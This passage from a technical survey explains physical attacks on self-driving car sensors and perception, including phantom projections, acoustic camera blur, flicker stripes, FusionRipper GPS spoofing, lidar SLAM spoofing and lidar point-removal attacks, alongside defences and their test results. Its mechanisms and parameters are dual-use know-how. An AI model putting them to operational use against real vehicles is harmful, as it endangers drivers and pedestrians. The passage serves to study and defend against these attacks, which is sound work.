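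Because these were closed-loop tests on a production car, they are stronger evidence of danger than any of the lidar results above. The attacks also required no knowledge of the detector and no signal timed to the sensor. An attacker who hacked the computer behind a real billboard could show the same image to every passing car. However, the tests used only a few staged scenes, and the projected pedestrian slowed the car only moderately.

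The camera worked correctly and recorded the light that reached it. The detector had learned the shapes and colours of real signs from training data that contained no projections labelled as false, so it classified a projected picture of a sign as a real sign. Unlike in an adversarial example, the attacker did not tune the picture to the network's errors.

A perfect model could often have distinguished a phantom sign from a real one. To demonstrate this, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which uses four small networks to check a detected sign in the camera's own images. They check whether the sign is in a plausible place, has a realistic surface, is too bright, and shifts between frames as a solid object would. A fifth network combines their outputs. GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms on the test images, and reduced the attack's average success rate against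 seven sign detectors from roughly 90% to under 1%.

That test was narrower than it appears from the numbers. The team collected images of real signs at night and of phantoms projected on nine surfaces, then used parts of the same collection for training and testing. The results give little evidence about a bright billboard by day. Even a perfect model may need to see enough of the scene to recognize a phantom, since a single sharp image of a sign, with the edges of the screen out of view, could fool a person too.

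### Blur from a loudspeaker

Many cameras contain a gyroscope and an accelerometer to steady the picture. When these sensors register a shake, the camera shifts its lens, its image sensor or the finished image in the opposite direction. The experiments of 2015 and 2017 had shown that sound at the right pitch can make both sensors register false motion. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to attack object detectors. The sound causes a false reading, the stabiliser compensates for it, and a still camera takes a blurred picture.

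The amount of blur follows from simple geometry. If the gyroscope reports a false roll at angular speed ω, and the camera exposes each picture for a time T, the image turns during the exposure by:

β = ωT

With a false reading of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, β is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. A detail 600 pixels from the centre of rotation then smears across about 6 pixels. False readings along other directions smear the image sideways, or towards and away from its centre.

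Blur can hide a car by softening its outline. It can also spread patches of colour into a shape that a detector classifies as a person or a bus. To find a suitable blur, the attacker simulates many versions of a scene and observes which objects the detector reports and with what confidence. The attacker does not need access to the network's weights.

Ji and colleagues first applied simulated blur to 400 recorded road images and ran five detectors on them, including Apollo's. They then fixed a phone with a stabilised camera inside a car, placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it, and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. They ran one of the five detectors, Faster R-CNN, on the phone's video. The table gives the success rates. Its two right-hand columns are directly comparable because both cover attacks on Faster R-CNN that aimed at one particular result, such as making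 it detect a truck that wasn't there.

| Aim of the attack | Simulated blur, any suitable result, all detectors | Simulated blur, one chosen result | Phone in a moving car, one chosen result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Not applicable | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 87.9% | 38–41% | 43.7% |
| Change an object's label | 95.1% | 21–31% | 43.1% |

The phone results therefore agree reasonably well with the simulation, but they come from only 12 five-second videos and vary widely between scenes. The attack created a truck in 17.1% of frames on a city street and a bus in 75.7% of frames at a crossroads.

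The evidence that the attack endangers real self-driving cars is much weaker. In a further test, 10 watts was enough to control the phone's gyroscope from 1.1 metres away, but the team tried no distance beyond 1.2 metres. The detector's output did not control the car, and the team did not attack an autonomous vehicle's camera. Ji and colleagues say it is unclear which products are at risk. A journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, adds two lane detectors to the vulnerable models.

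Whether the model is at fault depends on what the blur does. Attacks that create or relabel objects exploit a weakness in the network, because a person looking at the same blurred image would not see a pedestrian on an empty road. Attacks that hide objects are harder to attribute to the model. With mild blur, a hidden car may still be recognisable, and a better detector would find it. Heavy blur, like lidar jamming, removes detail that any observer would need, so even a perfect model could only slow the vehicle it controls.

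Removing the stabiliser might not solve the problem. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that low-frequency sound can shake a camera without stabilisation hardware enough to degrade a newer detector, YOLOv11, though the experiments used only one camera model. A more promising approach comes from *Banshee* (2026), which concerns tracking cameras on motorised mounts and suggests estimating the camera's movement from successive images to reveal false motion-sensor readings. This needs no extra sensor, so manufacturers could add it in a software update.

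### Stripes from a flickering lamp

The remaining camera attacks of 2021 exploited the rolling shutter, which reads an image line by line, so a flickering light can leave stripes across it. If each row of pixels starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the row above, and a lamp switches on or off every 1.5 milliseconds, the lamp changes state every 50 rows. The picture then contains bright and dark bands about 50 rows high. People see only a steady light, because the lamp flickers more than 300 times a second.

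The length of the exposure matters as well. Each row records the average light over its exposure:

g(y) = (1/T) × (total lamp light during the exposure of row y)

If T is 3 milliseconds, every row receives exactly one cycle of the lamp, so the bands disappear. A much shorter exposure gives sharp bands.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit an object with coloured lamps that flickered in a pattern calculated to produce a particular wrong label. They could not control when the camera took its picture, so the resulting stripes could appear at any height in the image. They therefore optimised the pattern to work at many stripe positions, and under varied lighting and viewing angles. In physical experiments, a standard image classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume, and the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time. It worked best at exposures shorter than 1/750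 of a second.

The tests used an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and the attacker had full access to it. They provide little evidence about a detector that has to find objects in traffic. A camera would normally use such short exposures in bright daylight, when the attacker's lamp would have to be visible against sunlight.

An attacker who aims the light at the camera no longer has to light up a whole scene. Baker and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, used a bright flickering source, such as a cheap laser, to produce stripes in the images from seven cameras. With the most effective flicker, they hid up to 75% of the objects that leading detectors would otherwise have found. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack, so the team added a component to the detector that recognises the stripes. Anyone near the camera could still see the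 light source. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, later developed a version that people would not notice.

Whether the model is at fault depends on how the attacker uses the light. A person can still recognise the mug in the striped picture, so the classifier is at fault there. A laser shining into the lens can saturate whole rows of pixels and erase what was there. If a pedestrian occupies only those rows, no model can recover the pedestrian from that picture, and the fix has to be a different shutter, another image or another sensor.

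## 2020 to 2026: GPS interference and vehicles that combine several position sources

False GPS signals could lead a yacht off course in 2013 because the crew had little else to check its position against. A self-driving car usually estimates its position by combining GPS with a lidar, whose scans it matches to a detailed stored map, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that measures the car's motion. Engineers call this *sensor fusion*. Many researchers expected it to defeat GPS spoofing because a false GPS position would conflict with the other sources and could not determine the result alone.

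On an ordinary road, a car in the middle of its lane touches the line after drifting only about 30 centimetres.

### How a Kalman filter weighs its sources

Most of these systems use a *Kalman filter*, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the car's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found it in 14 of 18 papers on fused localisation from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter alternates between two steps. It first uses the IMU to predict how far the car has moved, which makes the estimate less certain. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards a position reading from GPS or the lidar.

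For a single direction, such as left to right across the road, two numbers determine how far. P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the new reading. A variance is the square of a typical error, so an R of 0.04 means that the reading is typically off by 0.2 metres. The estimate moves by this fraction of the distance to the reading:

gain = P / (P + R)

Before it moves, the filter checks whether the reading is too far from the prediction to be plausible:

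test value = (reading − prediction)² / (P + R)

A common limit is 3.84. If P and R describe the errors correctly, genuine readings exceed it only 5% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts the GPS position one metre to the right, and R is 0.04. If the filter's estimate is precise, with P at 0.01, the test value is 1/0.05 = 20 and the filter rejects the reading. The largest shift that passes is about 44 centimetres, which moves the estimate only 9 centimetres with a gain of 0.2. If P is 0.36 instead, the test value for the one-metre shift is 1/0.40 = 2.5. The filter accepts the reading, and with a gain of 0.9 the estimate moves 0.9 metres.

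Accepting the GPS reading also reduces P, from 0.36 to 0.036, because the filter treats every accepted reading as new information. This can keep the next lidar reading from correcting the false position. A correct lidar reading now differs from the estimate by 0.9 metres. If its variance is also 0.04, its test value is 0.81/0.076, or about 10.7, and the outlier test rejects it, leaving the false position in place. If the lidar's variance is higher, say 0.36, the filter accepts the reading but moves the estimate back by only 8 centimetres.

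### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues looked for this failure in Apollo's fusion software, which had an average error of 5.4 centimetres in Baidu's own road tests. Baidu released the software only as a compiled program, so the researchers treated it as a black box. For every ten-second stretch of a recorded drive, they searched for the false GPS positions that would push the position estimate furthest sideways.

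Fusion protected the car in 76% of the stretches, where even the best sequence of false GPS readings could not shift the position estimate by 0.9 metres, the distance that takes a car off a local road. The first false reading typically shifted the estimate very little, and five lidar readings then pulled it back before the next GPS reading arrived.

In 14% of the stretches, however, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially. As in the example above, the filter had begun to reject the lidar, and GPS had become its main source of position. Shen and colleagues call this a *take-over*. It tended to happen when the variance of the filter or the lidar was already high, which ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching can cause. In simulated data without noise, the estimate never moved more than 7.6 centimetres.

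An attacker outside the car cannot read these variances, so in the team's attack, FusionRipper, the attacker infers them from how the car drives. In the first stage, the attacker follows the car and transmits a GPS position with a small, constant sideways shift. The car steers to keep its estimated position in the middle of the lane, so if the estimate moves right, the real car moves left. A real drift of about 30 centimetres suggests that the filter has become vulnerable. In the second stage, the attacker multiplies the false shift at each new GPS reading, so it grows exponentially.

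The team tested the attack on six recordings of real drives, one from Apollo in California and five from a South Korean dataset. The South Korean recordings lacked the map that Apollo's lidar software needs, so the team gave the filter the car's true position instead of a lidar estimate. This should have made the attack harder, because it removed the lidar's position errors. The table shows results first for attackers who could follow the car for up to two minutes, then for those who had to choose their settings in advance.

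| Aim of the attack | Sideways shift needed, local road / highway | Lowest success rate on any recording, best settings | Average success rate, settings chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the road | 0.9 m / 1.9 m | 97% | 84.2% |
| Enter the oncoming lane | 2.4 m / 2.9 m | 91.3% | 80.7% |

The last column is the better guide to a real attack. For the higher rates, the team chose settings for each recording by trying every combination on that same recording. For the last column, they tuned the settings on four of the South Korean recordings and tested them on the fifth. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. With the best settings, the attack could also shift the estimate by ten metres in more than 91% of cases.

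The attack needed both stages to succeed reliably. On the Apollo recording, the full attack drove the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for the first stage alone, 10.1% for the second alone and 3.7% for random false positions.

The team also tested the complete Apollo system in a closed-loop simulator. In two scenarios, one with an attack to each side, the car left its lane and hit a road barrier or a stop sign. They did not test a real car or transmit any signals, partly because of legal limits on GPS spoofing. They assumed that an attacker could set the position in the car's receiver precisely, with normal-looking signal quality, while tracking the real car to within several centimetres. No one has tested whether this is possible by radio in traffic. The attack did tolerate some error. When the team tripled the expected inaccuracies, its success rate at driving the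 car off the road fell to 84.3%.

It is also unclear how many other companies' cars are vulnerable, because Apollo's was the only production-quality fusion software the team could obtain. The team also tested two general robotics filters, but random false positions defeated them almost as often as FusionRipper did, so little can be learned about the attack from those tests. According to Synced (2021), the team warned 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving cars. Seventeen began to investigate, and one had started on a fix.

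FusionRipper works without any fault in a learned component. The Kalman filter follows fixed mathematical rules, and the controller correctly steers towards where the filter places the middle of the lane. In Apollo, perception only reports obstacles, and localisation alone determines whether the car is in its lane, so even a perfect obstacle detector would not keep it on the road. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists GPS dominating the fusion as a condition for GPS spoofing to affect the car's driving. An attacker using FusionRipper waits for that condition and then exploits it.

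### Speed and acceleration

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between take-overs and the IMU's readings, which suggested that the car's motion hardly mattered. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) disputed this. Its attack began sending false GPS signals when the car reached a certain speed, instead of waiting for it to drift. In turns that also involved acceleration, 16.7% of attempts caused a take-over.

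The explanation lies in the prediction step, where the filter calculates the car's velocity from its measured acceleration and estimated orientation. If the orientation is slightly wrong, the filter adds some of the acceleration in the wrong direction, and the error grows as the car accelerates harder. The team built their own filter and ran it on simulated data with almost no noise. The gain that the filter applied to GPS positions increased with acceleration.

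Attacks timed to the car's motion drove it off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper. They drove it into the oncoming lane in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 45.5%. The average time to leave the road fell only from 20.2 to 16.6 seconds, but the spread around that average fell from 12.3 to 3.6 seconds, which made the attack much more predictable. A vehicle also no longer had to follow the target throughout. FusionRipper's success rates were far lower in this comparison than in 2020, which suggests that they depend heavily on the test conditions.

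The evidence that acceleration makes the filter vulnerable is more convincing than the evidence that speed does. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that fast, steady driving also has this effect, because their filter became numerically less stable at higher speeds. But in the noise-free simulation of 2020, Apollo's filter resisted every attack on a car travelling at a steady 45 miles an hour. Speed alone was evidently not enough to cause a take-over in that software, though it may make one more likely when the sensors are noisy.

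### Lane lines as a check

FusionRipper moves the car out of its lane, which a camera can often detect. Many driver-assistance systems already use cameras to find lane lines. Fully self-driving systems generally did not use lane lines to check their position, because the lines show the car's position within a lane but not on the map. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a defence called LD3 around this check in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

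LD3 calculates the car's distance from the middle of the lane twice, once from the fused position and the map, and once from the camera. It then adds up the differences over time:

S = max(0, previous S + |difference| − b)

The constant b allows for ordinary errors. If b is 0.3 metres, repeated differences of 0.2 metres leave S at zero. A lasting difference of 0.5 metres adds 0.2 to S at every check, so S passes an alarm threshold of 0.5 at the third check. A single bad camera reading is therefore less likely to raise the alarm than a persistent disagreement.

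After an alarm, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 26 metres per second (about 94 kilometres an hour) takes 6.5 seconds and about 85 metres. The attack can continue while the car brakes, so LD3 also has to correct the car's position. It combines the camera's estimate with the fused position, giving less weight to whichever has recently deviated more from the middle of the lane.

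The team tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks based on four recordings. It detected every attack with no false alarms, and none moved the car far enough to drive it off the road. In four cases the car briefly crossed a lane line before returning. Detection alone would not have been enough, because when the car braked hard without correcting its position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording still succeeded. An earlier defence for drones and other small robots, which compares sensor readings with a model of the vehicle's physics, did little better than chance at detecting the attacks.

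In these tests, the team calculated how the attack would change the camera's lane measurements instead of filming a car as it drifted. They then tried LD3 on a research vehicle in a car park, at two and four metres per second. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the middle of the lane. Without LD3, it kept drifting until someone pressed the emergency button. The team added the false position shift in software, so this closed-loop test shows that the defence can control a real vehicle, but not that the radio attack works.

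LD3 also makes the car's safety depend on the neural network that finds the lane lines. Other researchers have fooled such networks with patterns on the road surface. LD3 stopped the car safely when the team simulated an attack on the lane detector, but the team acknowledges that a coordinated attack on the camera and GPS could in theory defeat it. That would be difficult, because an attacker would have to place the pattern on the road without knowing where the filter would become vulnerable. Stopping in a highway lane is also dangerous, though less so than leaving it without warning.

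### False walls and map matching

FusionRipper does not alter lidar data, but an attacker can also target the position that a vehicle calculates from its lidar. The software calculates this position by *scan matching*, which shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a stored map or earlier scans as closely as possible. Many systems build the map while the vehicle is driving, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

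Some points in a scan affect the position estimate far more than others. On a road between two long, flat walls with a single sign ahead, the points on the walls fix the vehicle's position across the road but not along it, because the scan fits equally well if it slides along the walls. Only the points on the sign fix the position along the road. If an attacker changes those few points, the estimate can be wrong by metres even though most of the scan is correct.

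*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a score for how vulnerable each place on a route is. The method first calculates the direction in which the scan fixes the position most weakly, and then finds the points that contribute most to fixing it in that direction. A single spoofing device can alter only about 80 degrees of the scan, so the score is high where those points lie close together, as they often do in open areas, and low where buildings surround the vehicle.

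In simulations, two of the three localisation programs had average errors below half a metre where scores were low and roughly two to four metres where scores were highest. The third, KISS-ICP, was less predictable. A false wall caused it an average error of 7.7 metres even in places with a fairly low score, so a low score does not guarantee safety.

The team then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. Removing points caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on the program, and injecting a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. All but the smallest of these errors exceed a typical lane width. Injection had done more damage than removal in the simulations, but the real device could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

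These are errors in the calculated position, and the test did not measure how they would have affected the vehicle's driving. The conditions also favoured the attacker. The team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which left fewer distant objects to match, and the localisation programs used the lidar alone, without an IMU or GPS.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many features, and its targets included two programs that combine lidar with an IMU. The earlier false wall curved around the lidar, so its points pulled the estimate in many directions and those pulls partly cancelled out. The new one is a flat wall or a corner, whose points pull the same way. It also moves towards or away from the lidar between scans. Scan matching ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, much as a Kalman filter rejects outliers, so the wall must move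 slightly less than that limit each time. Halving the limit in simulation also halved the most damaging wall speed.

In simulations based on recordings from a university campus, the new attack caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for the older wall. In an indoor test with a real lidar and spoofing device, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three programs. That rate comes from running each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random starting conditions, so it measures how consistently the software failed, not how often separate physical attacks would succeed. The lidar was an older model, and the team expects newer ones that vary the timing of their pulses to resist the attack better.

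Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the motion that the lidar software calculates with the motion that the IMU or wheel sensors measure. This comparison can reveal an attack because a laser cannot change how fast the wheels turn. If the two differ too much in direction or speed, the system discards the lidar position and uses dead reckoning until the attack ends, then restarts the lidar software. In simulation, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 97% of the errors it should have found. It also prevented the sudden jumps in position that the attack otherwise caused.

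The team did not test the defence on real hardware. Dead reckoning is also useful only for a short time. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 10 metres off after 20. Wheel sensors slow the growth of this error but do not stop it. A gradual attack might also stay below the alarm threshold, as the slow stage of the yacht trial did. The team had difficulty choosing a good threshold for an unfamiliar route.

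The scan-matching programs in these tests align shapes by geometry, without a trained model. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) targets systems in which a neural network selects the points to match. The attacker reverse-engineers the network to find the points it relies on, then removes them. This attack exploits both the sensor and the model. A better network might select points from more of the scene, but it would still fail if the remaining points did not determine the vehicle's position.

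### Interference in the field

GPS interference is common outside the laboratory, and most of the public figures concern aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. That estimate counts flights rather than events, and one event can affect many flights.

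BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported in June that GPS disruption in Latvian airspace remained high, with hundreds of cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to do more against spoofing and jamming of flight communications. The FAA also lacks continuous monitoring for jamming, according to Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026).

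Much of the public evidence of GPS interference comes from aircraft. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) describes maps such as GPSJAM, which use the navigation data that aircraft broadcast. An area where many aircraft report poor accuracy probably contains a jammer. Spoofing can be harder to detect this way, because a receiver that has accepted a false signal may still report good accuracy. The maps also don't reliably show interference on the road. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres can receive a signal from a ground transmitter more than 350 kilometres away, while hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth would shield most cars at that distance.

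On May 14, 2026, a medical plane hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, during deliberate GPS jamming, and all four people on board died. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that the jamming was part of a military exercise and that three other planes also had problems. Pilots had been warned in advance. An air traffic controller got the military to stop, but allowed the jamming to resume after the medical plane's pilots reported that they could see the airport and would land visually. The plane crashed shortly afterwards. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in August investigators were still examining whether the jamming had contributed. They expect to publish their final report in 2027.

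Shen, Won and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. That count is several years old, but EconoTimes still listed shipping among the sectors with growing exposure in November 2026. Reliable totals are scarce for drones, which are often the intended target of military jamming, because armed forces rarely publish how many they bring down.

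None of these reports describes a learned component that acted on a false or missing satellite position. The New Mexico plane had human pilots, and the shipping and aviation figures count disrupted receivers, not decisions by automated systems. The reports show that attackers and armed forces can interfere with satellite navigation over wide areas. The evidence that such interference could make a self-driving car leave its lane still comes from recordings, simulators and controlled vehicle tests.

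### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which provides the proof of origin that civil GPS signals lack. The European Union declared it operational in July 2025. Receivers need suitable software to use it.

Each participating satellite broadcasts its usual data with short authentication tags, which the system calculates from the data and a secret key. About 30 seconds later, the satellites broadcast the key, and the receiver uses it to recalculate the tags and check that they match. To confirm that the key is genuine, the receiver applies a one-way function to it, which should produce an earlier key that the receiver has already verified. The function is practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker cannot work out the next key from the previous ones.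 An attacker could still forge tags with a key that has been released, so the receiver must know the approximate time from another source to reject data that arrive after their key's release.

Authentication protects the content of a message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Shen, Won and colleagues note that even a satellite system with authentication remains vulnerable to the replay of genuine signals. Suppose an attacker retransmits the signal from a satellite low in the east 900 nanoseconds late, the one from overhead 1,000 nanoseconds late and the one from low in the west 1,100 nanoseconds late. The receiver treats the shared delay of 1,000 nanoseconds as an error in its own clock. The remaining differences shift its calculated position 30 metres east, as in the earlier example of forged signals. The authentication tags still pass the check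 because the messages are genuine.

Replay is harder than forgery because the attacker has to separate the signals and delay each by the right amount. A receiver with a stable clock might also detect the sudden jump in time. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites another proposal, Chimera, which would add hidden markers to the code that GPS receivers use to time each signal. This would make the timing as well as the message harder to forge, but it would not prevent every kind of replay.

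The delay in checking the tags also matters for cars, because FusionRipper took about 30 seconds on average. A car that used GNSS positions before authenticating them could leave its lane before the check failed. Waiting for authentication would avoid this, but a moving car needs a new position far more often than every 30 seconds. Authentication also cannot prevent jamming, which stops the receiver from receiving any message to check.

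A receiver with several antennas can detect some replayed signals by comparing the directions they come from, because a single spoofer sends every signal from the same place while real satellites are spread across the sky. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that this requires special antennas and closely synchronised measurements, which many vehicles lack. It proposes a detector based on a vision-language model, which is trained to interpret images and text together. The detector could use information that a Kalman filter ignores, but an attacker might then try to deceive the camera as well as the GPS receiver.

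## 2022 to 2026: newer lidars and attacks on moving vehicles

The lidar attacks of 2019 and 2020 made detectors report cars that did not exist, which would probably make a vehicle stop unnecessarily. Researchers then turned to hiding real objects, which can make a car drive into them, and to attacking lidars on moving vehicles. Meanwhile, manufacturers released lidars with features that made them much harder to spoof, although they had added those features for another purpose.

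### False points that erase real ones

A lidar usually keeps only the strongest echo from each direction. The sensor and the driving software then discard any point closer than a set minimum distance, because such readings are unreliable and often come from the vehicle's own roof. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used both rules in an attack they called physical removal. The attacker sends a pulse that is stronger than the echo from a pedestrian, timed so that the false point falls within the minimum distance. The lidar keeps the false echo instead of the real one, and the distance filter then deletes it, leaving no point in that direction. The attacker need not imitate an object or know which detector the car uses.

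The lidar in the study discarded points closer than 40 centimetres, and Apollo's default for that lidar was to discard points closer than 90 centimetres. Setting Apollo's limit to zero would not stop the attack, because the sensor applies its own filter first.

Indoors, the team could remove every point across 45 degrees of the scan. To find out how wide a gap an attacker would need, they deleted points from recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. Hiding every point took a gap of 8 degrees for pedestrians and 24 degrees for vehicles. Apollo's detector failed at smaller gaps, of 3 and 15 degrees, because it could not recognise the remaining fragments. Outdoors, the attack weakened with distance and in daylight, and the team tested it only up to 10 metres.

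They also drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a traffic cone at about 5 kilometres an hour, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. A person was driving, so this test measured only the effect on the sensor.

The evidence of collisions came from a simulator, in which Apollo drove at up to 32 kilometres an hour and the attack worked perfectly within a narrow gap. The car hit obstacles that had been hidden for only 40% of the drive. The reason is that a car needs a certain distance to stop:

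stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle travelling at 32 kilometres an hour and decelerating at 4 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if an obstacle reappears 8 metres ahead.

CARLO, the 2020 defence that looks for beams passing through a reported car, cannot help here because it checks only objects that the detector has reported. It made the attack slightly easier, because it sometimes rejected a real vehicle as a phantom when the detector had still recognised it from the few points that remained.

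Cao and colleagues proposed a simpler check. A normal scan has points in nearly every horizontal direction, even if only from the road, whereas physical removal leaves an empty wedge. Their program raises an alarm at any gap wider than one degree. It caught all 611 attacked scans the team recorded and raised no false alarms on 75 normal ones. On about 7,480 scans from the KITTI driving recordings, the false alarm rate was 0.02%. At ten scans a second, that is roughly one false alarm every eight minutes, which might be acceptable if an alarm triggers a brief check by other software, but not if it triggers an emergency stop. Another defence looked for shadows in the point cloud with no object to cast them. It caught 91.2% of attacks but also raised an alarm on 17.5% of normal scans, or nearly two a second.

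The gap check also depends on the wedge being empty. An attack that filled the wedge with meaningless points could pass it.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Physical removal requires precise timing. To place a false point within 40 centimetres of the lidar, the attacker must get a pulse to it less than three nanoseconds after it fires, so the attacker has to predict each of the lidar's pulses, as Shin and colleagues did in 2017.

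Newer lidars make this impractical by randomly varying the time between pulses. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, the false point moves by 15 metres. Points meant to form a wall, or to fall within the minimum distance, end up scattered.

Some newer lidars also use *pulse fingerprinting*, which checks whether a returning pulse matches the one the lidar sent. Manufacturers do not publish the details. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured two such lidars in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) and found that each sends two pulses for every point, with a varying interval between them. The lidar presumably accepts an echo only if the interval between its pulses matches the one sent, within some tolerance.

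Both features were originally meant to stop lidars on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with one another. Stronger fingerprints are possible, but doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which may be unsafe for eyes. Using more of a limited power budget for authentication also reduces the lidar's range.

An earlier study from the same research groups, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), tested nine older and newer lidars. Injection mostly failed against the newer ones, but a cruder attack called high-frequency removal still worked. The attacker doesn't need to predict the lidar's timing, because the attack fires strong pulses so rapidly that some arrive whenever the lidar is receiving. The lidar registers these pulses as echoes, and the points that should outline a car appear at random distances. The attack hid five cars from a detector. Fingerprinting reduced its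 success rate to 2.1%. None of the physical tests exceeded 10 metres.

Sato and colleagues suspected that the few successes against fingerprinting were coincidences, in which two of the attacker's pulses happened to have the right interval. In that case the chance of passing the check should be:

chance = tolerance / time between attack pulses, up to a maximum of 1

If the attack pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, about one attempt in ten succeeds. If they are closer together than the tolerance, some pair always matches, so the check provides no protection even though the attacker never learns the fingerprint.

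Firing faster overheats the laser, however, and its pulses become weaker than the real echoes. The team therefore fired rapidly only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which could let the laser rest up to 97% of the time. This method, which they called adaptive high-frequency removal, requires a rough idea of where the lidar is pointing, but not the nanosecond precision of the older attacks.

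In an indoor test from two metres away, ordinary high-frequency removal erased at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting lidars. The adaptive version erased 100% from one and 96% from the other, within a window 20 degrees wide. Widening the window to 60 degrees gave the laser less time to cool, and the shares erased fell to 90% and 38%. A third fingerprinting lidar had such a loose check that the ordinary attack erased every point in the window.

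These results support the explanation and suggest that a fingerprint's value depends on how strictly the lidar checks it. A tighter tolerance forces the attacker to fire faster, but heat limits the firing rate.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

An attacker at the roadside also has to keep a laser aimed at a small sensor on an approaching car. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres. Cao and colleagues had used an ordinary camera and a detector trained on pictures of lidars to locate the sensor. When Sato and colleagues tried that approach, it worked at 5 metres but never at 10, because the lidar was too small in the picture.

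Their alternative was to find the lidar with an infrared camera. A lidar constantly emits infrared light, so it appears as a bright spot, whatever its shape and even at night. In indoor tests at 20 metres, this method located three different lidars at least 90% of the time. The team combined it with a motorised mount and a beam wide enough to allow for small aiming errors, and could then follow a lidar from about 110 metres.

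They tested the system on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The spoofer was 10 metres from the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour, and fed the scans to a detector. They used ordinary high-frequency removal against a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar they had not identified as using fingerprinting. They used the adaptive attack against a Hesai AT128, which does use fingerprinting.

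The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when the car was moving at 60 kilometres an hour. The miss rates without an attack are converted from the team's baseline detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
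| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon results are the basis for the study's main claim, a success rate of at least 96% down to 20 metres. A car at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 20 metres to brake, so one that first detects the pedestrian at that distance can barely stop even if it reacts instantly. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

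The numbers are imprecise. At ten scans a second, a car at this speed covers 10 metres in about six scans, so four runs would give only about 24 scans for each row. A rate of 96% could then mean that the detector found the pedestrian in only one scan. But the pattern is consistent across all six speeds, and without an attack the detector reliably found the pedestrian at 10 to 40 metres.

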